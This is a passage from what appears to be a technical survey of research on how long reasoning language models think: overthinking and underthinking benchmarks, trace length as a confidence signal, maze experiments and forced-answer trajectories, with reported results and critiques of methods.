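Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, built a test of both overthinking on easy problems and underthinking on hard ones. For the easy problems, they had a language model write questions in 72 subjects and kept only those that an ordinary model answered correctly eight times out of eight. One question is how many centimeters long a 1-meter steel rod is. Adding 133 of the easiest MATH problems brought the total to about 1,460. For the hard problems, they kept tasks on which a small model with thinking beat a much larger model without it by more than 10 percentage points. This left 11 kinds of puzzle and two sets of competition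 problems.

On the easy questions, a correct answer after $T$ thinking tokens earns

$$s = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{T}{1000}\right)$$

and a wrong answer earns nothing. This is a simplified form of their measure, which averages accuracy over every token limit from 0 to 1,000. A correct answer after 154 tokens earns about 0.85, and one after 1,000 tokens earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the easy score and the accuracy on hard tasks, which stays close to the lower of the two.

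| Model | Accuracy, easy | Thinking tokens, easy | Easy score | Accuracy, hard | Tokens, hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | 96.9% | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9% | 1,501 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking on | 98.3% | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5% | 12,057 | 23.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.1% | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9% | 4,968 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking on | 99.3% | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3% | 14,035 | 64.2 |
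| o3 | 97.5% | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0% | 6,273 | 71.1 |

OpenAI's o3 had the best overall score of the 33 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The ranking depends heavily on the 1,000-token cutoff. Qwen3-235B ranked lower with thinking on than off, although thinking almost tripled its accuracy on the hard tasks. The choice of hard tasks also favored thinking models, because only tasks on which thinking helps were included.

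Some of the thinking on easy questions looks less excessive under the rule from the first section, which subtracts $2 \times 10^{-5}$ from accuracy for each thinking token. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 97.4% of the easy questions correctly with thinking off, and 706 tokens of thinking raised its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, more than the 1.4-point penalty. Qwen3-235B gained 1.4 points from 1,632 tokens, less than the 3.3-point penalty. By this rule, Qwen3 overthinks the easy questions on average and Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't.

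### When more thinking loses the right answer

These studies mostly treat overthinking as a waste of tokens. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, distinguish wasteful overthinking from harmful overthinking. They split a finished trace into steps at its line breaks and force an answer before the first step and after each one. They force each answer by appending the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of a final answer. The earliest point at which the forced answer is correct gives the smallest sufficient budget, which they use as the problem's difficulty for that model.

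Thinking beyond that budget is overthinking. It is called verbose if the final answer is still correct and harmful if the model ends up wrong. In one harmful case, a model correctly counted six bricks in a picture, then wrote that two were missing on the right side and answered five.

Most of the experiments used models that answer questions about images, but some used two text models, Qwen3 and InternS1. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each, and AIME is the mathematics contest from the previous section.

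| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy at natural length | Accuracy if stopped at first correct step | Steps, natural length | Steps, stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 126 | 29 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 373 | 30 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 177 | 31 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 514 | 145 |

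The difference between the second and third accuracy columns is the share of questions on which continued thinking did harm. Qwen3 reached the right answer and then lost it on 22% of the GPQA questions and a third of the AIME problems.

Nobody could build a model that stops at the first correct step, because finding that step requires the answer key. The third column also overstates what the models can do, since it gives them one guess per step and counts the question as solved if any guess is right. On a question with four options, random guesses at eight steps would include the right option 90% of the time. Some of the "lost" answers on GPQA were therefore probably lucky guesses.

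Chance can't account for all of the harmful share that Caldarella and colleagues report. In their image benchmarks, the share was larger for free-form answers than for multiple choice (24% against 11%), although free-form answers are harder to get right by luck. It was also larger on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, than on multiple-choice GPQA. Still, a right answer can first appear before the model has solved the problem.

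The cause of the losses is easier to see in the image models. A judge model compared the last correct step with the final wrong trace in 4,842 cases. Misreading the picture on a second look and drawing a conclusion that didn't follow were more common causes than calculation errors, which were never the main cause for any pairing of model and benchmark. This resembles the rechecking described in the first section, except that here each new check brings a new chance of error.

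The recounting could also come from doubt, since a model that was sure of the six bricks would have had little reason to recount them. The study recorded whether each forced answer was right, but not how probable the model considered it, so its results are compatible with either explanation.

### Letting the model decide how much to think

Aggarwal and colleagues point out that many leading models come in separate thinking and non-thinking versions, and the user has to choose between them for each question. The obvious improvement is for the model to make this choice itself.

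The methods they tried included rewards for shorter traces, a router that sends each question to one mode or the other, and prompts that ask for an appropriate amount of thinking. These often raised the score at one end of their benchmark but lowered it at the other.

Caldarella and colleagues compared DualMind-VLM, which is trained to decide for each image question whether to reason at all, with VL-Rethinker, whose training encourages it to reflect. DualMind-VLM used 11.2 steps on average and VL-Rethinker used 23.4, with almost the same accuracy (66.3% and 66.6%). DualMind-VLM lost a right answer on 8.6% of questions, compared with 11.1% for VL-Rethinker. The two models come from different groups, so other differences may contribute, but the results suggest that a model can learn to skip much of its unnecessary thinking while most of the harmful thinking remains.

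A model could decide how much to think by recognizing types of question that rarely need thinking, without estimating its own chance of being right. A good score on a test of adaptive thinking therefore doesn't show which cue the model uses.

### Questions that cannot be answered

Some questions can't be answered because they leave out a necessary fact. An invented example is "A farmer sells some of his 40 sheep and then buys 6. How many does he have?" *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models wrote two to four times as many tokens on such questions as on well-defined ones, and that the extra tokens didn't help them notice the missing fact. Non-reasoning models wrote shorter responses and quickly pointed out that something was missing.

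The reasoning models often noticed the problem early but did not commit to that judgment. Instead, they kept rereading the question and guessing what the user might have meant.

These questions can't be ranked by difficulty because there is nothing to solve, but they do leave the answer uncertain. Longer traces are therefore expected if uncertainty makes models think longer. They also clearly violate the stopping rule in the first section, because more thinking can't recover the missing number. The model should say that the number is missing and stop.

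Reasoning models probably write long traces on unanswerable questions because reinforcement learning of the kind described for DeepSeek-R1 uses questions with checkable answers. If every training question has an answer, training never rewards a model for replying that a question has none, but sometimes rewards it for continuing to look. Unanswerable questions are also unfamiliar in form, though, so the long traces could be a reaction to that.

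### Underthinking: good ideas dropped too soon

Wang, Liu and colleagues described a different failure on hard problems in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (January 2025). They define underthinking as the tendency to abandon promising lines of reasoning too early, so even a very long trace can show it. In their main example, QwQ-32B-Preview went through 25 lines of thought in 7,681 tokens on one problem. The first was sound, but the model left it and ended with a guess.

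"Thoughts Are All Over the Place" collected phrases that can mark a change of approach, such as "alternatively", and used a language model to find them in each response and classify each one as a real change or only a manner of speaking. On 30 AIME problems from 2024, the reasoning models switched approach 418% more often in wrong responses than in right ones, and the wrong responses were 225% longer.

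Frequent switching could simply mean that the model had no good ideas. To test this, Wang and colleagues gave each abandoned line of thought to two other reasoning models, together with the problem and the correct answer. They asked whether the line could lead to that answer if someone carried it through. If at least one of the two gave the highest confidence score, the line counted as correct. They then gave each wrong response an underthinking score:

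$$u = 1 - \frac{g}{L}$$

$L$ is again the length of the response, and $g$ is the number of tokens up to the end of the first correct line of thought. In the example, that line ended at token 411, so the score is 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95. If a response contains no correct line, $g$ equals $L$ and the score is 0. A model's score on a benchmark is the average over its wrong responses. For example, a model with three wrong responses that score 0.95, 0.50 and 0 has an underthinking score of 0.48.

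| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Underthinking score (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 84.3% | 58.2 |
| MATH, level 5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.5% | 65.4 |
| GPQA | QwQ-32B-Preview | 59.6% | 48.3 |
| GPQA | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2% | 58.8 |
| AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 46.7% | 65.0 |
| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3% | 37.0 |

The better model has the higher score on two benchmarks and the lower score on the third. On AIME, DeepSeek-R1 got 8 of the 30 problems wrong, so its score of 37.0 is an average over only eight responses. A model with no useful ideas would also score 0, the best possible score.

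A larger problem is that the judges make mistakes. Wang and colleagues checked their method on 90 examples, and it recognized 82.9% of correct lines of reasoning and 81.8% of incorrect ones, so it called about 18% of the incorrect lines correct. If a wrong response contains ten incorrect lines and the errors are independent, the judges have an 87% chance ($1 - 0.818^{10}$) of approving at least one. The researchers report that more than 70% of wrong responses contain at least one correct line, but errors of this size could produce such a figure even if no line were correct. The errors are probably not independent, since the judges may misjudge every line on some problems and none on others. Even so, the 70% figure is weak evidence that the models could have reached the right answer.

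The best evidence comes from an intervention on the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. For the first 600 tokens of each line of thought, Wang and colleagues subtracted 3 from the scores of words that signal a switch, such as "alternatively". This multiplies a word's odds by $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, so a 30% probability of writing "alternatively" falls to about 2%.

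| Model and benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Switching words before | Switching words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH level 5 | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose every time, so the models did switch too readily. But when DeepSeek-R1 was prompted to complete every idea, its accuracy fell slightly, to 72.4%. Larger reductions in switching also didn't consistently bring larger gains. QwQ gained the most on AIME, where its switching words fell by only 14%, and little on GPQA, where they fell by 65%. If premature switching were the main reason for wrong answers, halving it should have helped more than it did.

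Most switches on hard problems may therefore be harmless, or even sensible reactions to an approach that isn't working. Wang and colleagues also found that the number of lines of thought rises with the difficulty level in MATH. Using the same problems and two of the same models, Chen and colleagues found that the number of complete solutions falls as difficulty rises. On harder problems, then, the models change approach more often before they have an answer and recheck it less often afterwards. Doubt could explain the changes of approach, but it is a poor explanation for the extra rechecking of easy answers.

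### Mazes with an exact measure of difficulty

In the maze experiment by Palod and colleagues from the first section, the length of the model's reasoning tracked the number of A\* operations only on familiar kinds of maze. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this result.

They report correlation as Pearson's $r$, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and Spearman's $\rho$, which measures only how consistently harder mazes get longer reasoning. Both are 0 when there is no such relationship and 1 when it is perfect.

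| Test mazes | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Same generator as the training mazes (corridors, no loops) | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Unfamiliar generator (randomly scattered walls) | 0.02 | 0.02 |

On the familiar mazes, trace length ranked the problems almost perfectly by difficulty. The much lower Pearson value probably reflects a few traces that reached the 32,000-token limit, since such outliers distort a linear correlation far more than a ranking. On the unfamiliar mazes, trace length had no relationship to difficulty.

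The correlation of 0.02 doesn't prove that length is unrelated to difficulty on unfamiliar mazes, because the model solved none of the 1,000 it was given. There is no reason to expect the length of its working to follow anything when it fails completely. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained a second model, on mazes with scattered walls, which solved between 20% and 62% of the mazes from each of five generators. Its Spearman correlation across all five was 0.51, which suggests that some of the relationship between length and difficulty remains where the model has some ability.

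Another of their experiments helps explain why the first model did so badly on grids without walls. They trained a model on mazes whose A\* working took 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 68% of new mazes in that range and 73% of mazes that needed less than 1,000 tokens, but only 16% of those that needed 4,000 to 4,500. The model did no worse on mazes easier than any in its training set when they had the same kind of layout, so the first model probably failed on empty grids because they looked unfamiliar.

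Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the training data so that each maze was paired with the intermediate steps for a different maze. The model trained on this data solved 83% of mazes of the type seen in training, compared with 80% for the model trained on the correct steps. Writing intermediate text can therefore help a model even when the content and length of that text in its training data were unrelated to the problem.

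These experiments show that a high correlation between length and difficulty can come from imitation. The first model learned to write out the steps of A\* search, which are longer for harder mazes, so its output was longer for those mazes too. This didn't require the model to estimate how hard a maze was or how likely it was to fail.

The maze experiments can't show how a large reasoning model behaves when it is unsure. The maze models had a vocabulary of only 944 tokens, which described cells, costs and search operations. Their training examples contained no equivalent of "wait" or "alternatively", so they couldn't express hesitation or learn when it helps. Large models also learn from far more varied text, so fewer problems are as unfamiliar to them as a scattered-wall maze was to the small model. Palod and colleagues suggest that methods for shortening traces may rest on a flawed premise,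 because length doesn't reliably indicate effort. That doesn't follow, because a trace can be wastefully long even if its length doesn't indicate effort.

### Length does grow with difficulty

Despite these failures, most of the evidence on large models shows longer traces for harder problems. Chen et al. and Wang et al. both found that token counts rose with the MATH difficulty level. In the *OptimalThinkingBench* results above, every thinking model wrote far more on the hard tasks. The ratio of hard to easy token counts was about 7 for Qwen3-235B, 27 for o3 and 32 for GPT-OSS-120B. However, the easy counts include only the thinking, while the hard ones appear to include the whole output. A model that applied the same routine to every question would have a ratio near 1.

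The simple-query experiments vary difficulty in the smallest steps. Zhang and colleagues used school problems sorted by grade, the harder GSM8K school problems, and date problems of increasing complexity. The figures are for Qwen3-235B, and the last two columns give word counts.

| Problems | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Response, thinking off | Thinking, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
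| School, grade 1 | 97.4% | 100% | 47 | 256 |
| School, grade 5 | 76.0% | 90.4% | 127 | 554 |
| GSM8K | 74.8% | 91.5% | 118 | 890 |
| Dates, level 1 | 95.9% | 99.4% | 71 | 162 |
| Dates, level 3 | 32.2% | 52.5% | 309 | 2,256 |
| Dates, level 5 | 8.7% | 45.4% | 324 | 3,079 |

Thinking gets longer at every step in the table, and in most cases so does the same model's response with thinking off. Harder problems need longer solutions, so any model that writes out its solution will write more for them, however sure it is. The fair test is whether thinking grows faster than an ordinary solution does.

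In the data from Chen and colleagues, reasoning models did not lengthen their responses to harder problems by a larger factor than an ordinary model did. Between the school problems and the competition problems, the average response grew by a factor of 3.3 for the ordinary Llama model, which doesn't stop to reconsider, and by a factor of 3.2 for both QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning models wrote several times as much as Llama on both sets. These averages can be explained without a mechanism that responds to uncertainty.

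On the date problems, however, Qwen3-235B's thinking became 19 times as long between levels 1 and 5, while its response with thinking off became 4.5 times as long. From level 3 to level 5, the response with thinking off hardly changed in length, but the thinking became a third longer as accuracy fell. Here the model does seem to put in extra effort where it struggles. The cause could be uncertainty, or it could be that the harder versions require counting over thousands of days and Qwen3 counts more of them explicitly when it has room.

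### Difficulty and the model's own uncertainty

A model's thinking length can therefore be out of proportion to a problem's difficulty and still track the model's uncertainty. The question about 2 + 3 is the clearest case of overthinking in this literature, but it has two possible explanations. The model may have been certain of the answer and kept writing out of habit, or it may have been unsure what the user wanted. People rarely ask a powerful model to add 2 and 3 without some catch, and the passage on modular arithmetic looks like a search for one. In the second case, the model's uncertainty was misplaced, but its thinking did respond to it.

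The same ambiguity exists on hard problems. If a model has high confidence in a wrong answer to a competition problem and stops after 500 tokens, it has thought too little for the problem's difficulty but the right amount for its confidence. It would think longer if its confidence were more accurate, but not if it only responded more strongly to the confidence it already has.

A good match is just as ambiguous, since harder problems also tend to have longer solutions.

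Researchers could help settle the 2 + 3 case by making the model answer after the first 39 tokens and recording the probability it gives to 5. If that probability is already close to 1 and the model doesn't suspect a trick, the remaining 862 tokens are hard to attribute to doubt. If it is much lower, the model's low confidence needs explaining. The first of the four tests, which compares several attempts at the same problem, is the corresponding check for problems in general.

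## Whether thinking length reflects the model's own doubt

Thinking length can serve as a confidence score for a single answer. If a model tends to write more when it is likely to be wrong, a reader can treat a long trace as a warning without asking the model how confident it is. This can work whether or not doubt made the trace long.

### Trace length as a confidence score

*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six reasoning models derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. The models answered up to 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, including trivia, medical exams, graduate-level science and guessing from census data whether someone's income is above a threshold. One prompt asked for confidence as a phrase such as "Highly likely", another asked for a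 number from 0 to 100, and a third asked for five best guesses with a number for each.

The researchers then ranked the answers by trace length, treating the shortest as the most confident, and computed the AUROC against correctness. The table shows their results for the larger models, averaged over all datasets and prompts. The first row is for an ordinary chat model from the same family.

| Model | Reported confidence | Trace length | Both combined |
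|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (ordinary) | 0.685 | 0.601 | 0.684 |
| iw-SFT | 0.725 | 0.732 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.723 | 0.745 | 0.772 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.756 |
| R1-Distill | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.731 |

For every reasoning model, the AUROC of thinking length is within 0.03 of the AUROC of reported confidence. When the prompt asked only for an answer and not for confidence, the average AUROC of length changed by at most 0.005 in the three larger models that Devic and colleagues tested this way.

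The researchers combined the two measures by rescaling each to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 within a dataset and adding them, counting shorter traces as more confident. Suppose the average trace is 2,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, and average confidence is 85 with a standard deviation of 10. An answer with 1,000 tokens and a confidence of 80 gets +1 for length and −0.5 for confidence, or +0.5 in total. They counted 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and dataset in which this sum did best. On average it beat the better of the two measures by about 0.03, so each contains some information that the other lacks.

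Reasoning training strengthened a weak length signal that was already present. The ordinary model averages 0.60, and it reached 0.76 on trivia with the five-guess prompt, so Devic and colleagues go a little too far in saying that the signal is not present before training. All six reasoning models were trained, directly or through a parent model, on traces from DeepSeek-R1, so the six results may all reflect that one model's habit.

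The researchers also capped responses at 4,096 tokens. A trace that hit the cap before reaching an answer would presumably count as wrong and be among the longest, which would make length seem a better predictor of errors than it is. But in separate runs with twice the cap, length still averaged 0.728 for OpenThinker2 and 0.693 for Skywork-OR1, so the cap probably explains little of the result.

### Difficulty and length bias

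Devic and colleagues tested whether difficulty explains the link between length and errors by running OpenThinker2 on 10,000 mathematics questions that another language model had rated for difficulty. Length still predicted correctness better than chance among questions with the same rating.

This rules out only the simplest version of the explanation, because OpenThinker2 can find one question much harder than another with the same rating. In the main experiments, most models also answered each question only once, always choosing the most likely token, so there were no repeated attempts to compare.

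The training algorithm could also have created the link. GRPO, the group-comparison method from the first section, commonly divides each response's advantage by its length. In the example there, a wrong attempt had an advantage of −0.58, which is −0.00058 per token over 1,000 tokens and −0.000058 per token over 10,000. Training therefore penalizes each token of a long wrong response less, which could teach a model to write longer responses when it is wrong.

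Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for about 200 steps with this division and again without it. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with the division and to 0.591 without it, so the bias isn't necessary for the signal to grow. But both gains are only about 0.03, while the larger reasoning models score 0.07 to 0.14 higher than their ordinary counterpart, so the experiment leaves most of that difference unexplained.

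### Forking tokens

Devic and colleagues prefer an explanation based on "forking" tokens. These are words that a model tends to write where its next-token entropy is high, meaning the text could easily have continued differently. To find them, the researchers recorded the entropy over the 30 most likely tokens at each position, averaged it for each word, and kept the 50 words with the highest averages. The list for Skywork-OR1 includes "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait", but also "recap", "people" and "yeah".

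They then scored each answer by how many of these words its trace contained. For OpenThinker2, this count had an average AUROC of 0.738, against 0.728 for trace length in the same runs. Counting a single word did almost as well (0.724), and on seven of the ten datasets that word was "maybe". The researchers used the correct answers to choose the word, so its score is somewhat inflated.

They argue that length works as a confidence signal largely because longer traces contain more forking tokens. But a longer text contains more of almost any common word. The rank correlation between trace length and the forking-token count was typically above 0.8, so the two scores could hardly differ much. A better test would count forking tokens per thousand tokens, or compare the 50 words with 50 equally common words of low entropy.

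The proposed role of training is also doubtful. Devic and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning raises the entropy of forking tokens to encourage exploration. But in their lists, "considering" has an average entropy of 1.24 in Skywork-OR1 and 2.05 in the ordinary Qwen model, and "sometimes" has 1.19 and 2.10. The two models write very different texts, so these figures don't refute the idea, but they don't support it either.

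*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) suggests that reasoning models produce words such as "wait" and "but" out of habit. In 6,023 responses, such words appeared 106 times per response on average, and the models consistently gave them high probability. Testing whether they appear where the model is unsure requires evidence from individual steps, which a later section covers.

### Longer for hard questions, shorter for right answers

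Reasoning models tend to think longer on questions they find harder. *Think Fast* (2026) compared how many reasoning tokens models use with how accurate they are when they must answer without thinking. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the rank correlation was about −0.7, so it tended to use more tokens on questions it was less able to answer immediately. We would expect this pattern whether thinking length reflects the model's doubt or only the question's difficulty.

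In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) held difficulty constant by comparing attempts at the same question. They collected 20 attempts per question from four open models, on 90 competition mathematics problems and the 198 hardest questions of GPQA, and compared the shortest, the longest and a random one. They left out attempts that hadn't finished thinking after 32,768 tokens. The table gives accuracy.

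| Model | Mathematics: shortest | Random | Longest | GPQA: shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% | 69.1% | 65.1% | 57.6% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% | 64.7% | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% | 64.7% | 63.7% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 63.1% |

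An unusually long attempt is usually a stronger sign of a wrong answer than an unusually short one is of a right answer. In mathematics, the longest attempt was 12 to 19 percentage points less accurate than a random one, while the shortest was only 2 to 5 points more accurate, except for Nemotron, where the gain was 16.

Hassid and colleagues also sorted the questions into thirds by each model's success rate. In mathematics, traces for the hardest third were two to three times as long as traces for the easiest. So harder questions take more thinking, while among attempts at one question the shorter ones are more often right. An invented example with ten attempts at each of two questions shows how both can hold:

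| Question | Right attempts | Their average length | Wrong attempts | Their average length | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 9 | 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| Harder | 4 | 6,000 | 6 | 9,000 | 7,800 |

Traces for the harder question are seven times as long as those for the easier one, but within each question the right attempts are shorter than the wrong ones. A right attempt at the harder question is still three times as long as the wrong attempt at the easier one, so no single token count works as a warning level for both. If every attempt had the average length for its question, length could not be used to tell right attempts from wrong ones on the same question. Its AUROC over all 20 attempts would still be 0.77, which is higher than the average for any model that Devic and colleagues tested.

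The within-question pattern did not hold in the hardest third of GPQA, where right answers were no shorter than wrong ones for any of the four models. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 17,900 tokens for both. Guessing is one likely reason, since a correct guess can follow the same kind of muddled reasoning as a wrong one.

### Abandoned branches

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, asked which feature of a long trace goes with failure. They took ten reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and collected 16 traces per question on 300 competition mathematics problems and the same 198 GPQA questions. To remove differences between questions, they subtracted each question's average from both variables before correlating them:

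$$r = \text{corr}\left(x_{qa} - \bar{x}_q,\;\; y_{qa} - \bar{y}_q\right)$$

Here $x_{qa}$ is the length (or another feature) of attempt $a$ at question $q$, and $y_{qa}$ is 1 if the attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the attempts at a question average 5,000 characters and half are right, a wrong attempt of 6,000 characters contributes the pair (+1,000, −0.5). Questions that a model always or never got right drop out, because they provide no comparison between right and wrong attempts.

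In most models, shorter traces were more often correct on both sets of questions. The link was clearest on the harder mathematics problems and mixed on the easier ones. Traces with a smaller share of "review", meaning text that checks or restates earlier work without advancing it, were also more often correct in most models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception in mathematics, where its attempts with more review were more often correct.

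The most consistent predictor was the failed-step fraction:

$$\text{FSF} = \frac{\text{steps in abandoned branches}}{\text{all steps}}$$

Feng and colleagues computed the fraction of failed steps by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph of steps and mark the attempts that the model abandoned. A trace with 16 steps, 4 of them in an abandoned attempt, has a fraction of 0.25. Because "failed" means abandoned, a trace in which the model goes confidently and directly to a wrong answer scores 0. A lower fraction was associated with higher accuracy in all ten models and on both sets of questions. Claude didn't have the correct answers, but it may still have marked more steps as failed in traces that looked confused.

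Picking the attempt with the lowest fraction, out of 64 attempts at each problem in the 2025 AIME, also raised accuracy by about 5 to 13 percentage points over picking at random. Picking the shortest attempt helped less, and for GPT-OSS-120B it didn't help at all. These results show only that the fraction correlates with correctness, because choosing among finished traces does not change them, though Feng and colleagues present the results as causal evidence.

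Their editing experiment intervened directly on 240 mathematics traces that had ended in wrong answers. They found an abandoned branch in each trace and had the model continue eight times from just after the branch and eight times from just before it. The third column gives the results when a short summary replaced the branch.

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarized |
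|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the abandoned branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points, so the text of an approach can hurt a model even after the model has given up on it. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary traces, because the researchers chose traces that had gone wrong, and their dead ends were likely to be unusually misleading.

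A dead end adds tokens and lowers the chance of a right answer. This alone can make long attempts less accurate, even if the model's confidence doesn't affect how long it continues.

### A long trace can be a trace that went wrong

Suppose a problem says that the sides of a rectangle are the roots of $x^2 - 5x + 6$ and asks for the longer side. The roots are 2 and 3, so the answer is 3. In one attempt, the model miscopies the last sign, gets the roots 6 and −1, and finds that a side can't have length −1. It gets the same roots again with the quadratic formula, looks for a different reading of the question, and answers 6. The trace is several times as long as a successful one. A reader who took its length as a sign of doubt would be right to distrust the answer, but the miscopied sign caused both the length and the error.

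The model may have kept going because the impossible side made it unsure. To test this, researchers would have to stop several attempts at the same question at the same early point, measure the model's confidence in its answer, and see whether the less confident attempts continue for longer. They should also compare attempts that have reached the same intermediate answer, so that an earlier error can't explain the difference. Devic et al., Hassid et al. and Feng et al. all relate length to whether the final answer is right, not to how sure the model was along the way.

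Longer reasoning can also make a model less accurate. In the cases Caldarella and colleagues call harmful, a model reaches the right answer, then keeps reasoning and loses it.

Even if longer thinking goes with lower reported confidence, the model's doubt may not have caused the extra length. *Errorless Irrationality* (2026), a paper on human category learning, reports that people's slower decisions go with lower confidence, a finding it dates back more than a century. It also cites evidence that people's certainty depends partly on how long they took. Similarly, a model that rates its answer with its whole trace in view could give a lower rating because the trace was long and winding, even if it had been confident while writing it.

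### Making the task itself uncertain

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by varying the uncertainty of a task and measuring how thinking length changes. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025) added noise to analogy puzzles to imitate unreliable perception. As the noise increased, o3-mini's average output grew from 7,209 to 18,589 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1's stayed roughly constant. Less certain input therefore doesn't always lengthen a model's thinking. The o3-mini result is harder to interpret because noise also makes the puzzles harder to solve, and both models became much less accurate.

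*Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes the Horizon Task, a cleaner design from psychology. A player chooses between two slot machines to win as much as possible. The first four plays are fixed, either two on each machine or one on the first and three on the second. The player then gets one free choice or six. The player sees four payouts after either start, so the arithmetic is much the same, but after the uneven start one machine is less well known. Information about that machine is more useful with six free choices than with one, because the player can use it in later choices.

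If a reasoning model thought longer after uneven starts with similar payouts, difficulty would be a poor explanation. But the uneven start is visible in the prompt, so the model could be reacting to that alone. The result would show that thinking length responds to uncertainty in the situation, but it would not be enough to show metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking.

*Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* gives some reason for that caution. Its task separates gathering evidence from drawing conclusions from it. Extended reasoning greatly improved models' conclusions but only modestly improved their choice of what evidence to gather, where knowing what they are unsure of should help most.

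## Finding the point where the answer is settled

A model may work on an open question until the end of a 5,000-token trace, or it may reach an answer after 500 tokens and use the other 4,500 to check it. Trace length doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers force the model to answer at different steps and look for the settled point. After this step, the forced answer no longer changes and the model stays confident in it. If a model's own uncertainty governed how long it thinks, the trace should end soon after this point.

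### Cutting the trace after every step

The basic procedure is to split a finished trace into steps and force the model to answer before the first step and after each one, as Caldarella and colleagues did to find the first correct step. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) calls the resulting series of forced answers an answer trajectory.

Researchers mark the settled point in this series in different ways. Here is an invented trace for the divisibility problem from the first section, where the right answer is 47:

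| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 50 | 53 | 53 | 47 | 53 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Confidence | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

*Drop the Act* (2026) takes the first step at which the forced answer is correct, which is step 3, even though the answer goes back to 53 a step later. *Concise-9B* (2026) takes the first step from which every forced answer matches the model's final answer, which is step 5. A third group, discussed below, takes the step with the largest jump in confidence, which is step 7. Five of the eight steps are superfluous by the first definition and only one by the last.

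The choice also matters in real data. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) requires the forced answer to be correct and stay correct at every later cut. On its arithmetic problems, models could sometimes give the right answer before any working, but they usually got it wrong at a later cut, and the stable answer came near the end of the trace.

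Forcing an answer can also introduce errors. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut the traces of five open models at every tenth of their length and asked for a single-letter answer. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell sharply between 90% and 100% of its own trace. In 27% of its traces, it had written a typesetting command that boxes the final answer, and this pushed the forced answer toward the letter A.

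They also checked whether forced answers depend on the trace's content. Across two multiple-choice benchmarks, the full trace raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points over no thinking. Random tokens of the same length changed it by −4 to +4 points, a trace from a different question by −18 to +3, and the right trace with its tokens shuffled by 0 to +11. So most of the gain came from reasoning about the question.

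### A probe and an outside reader

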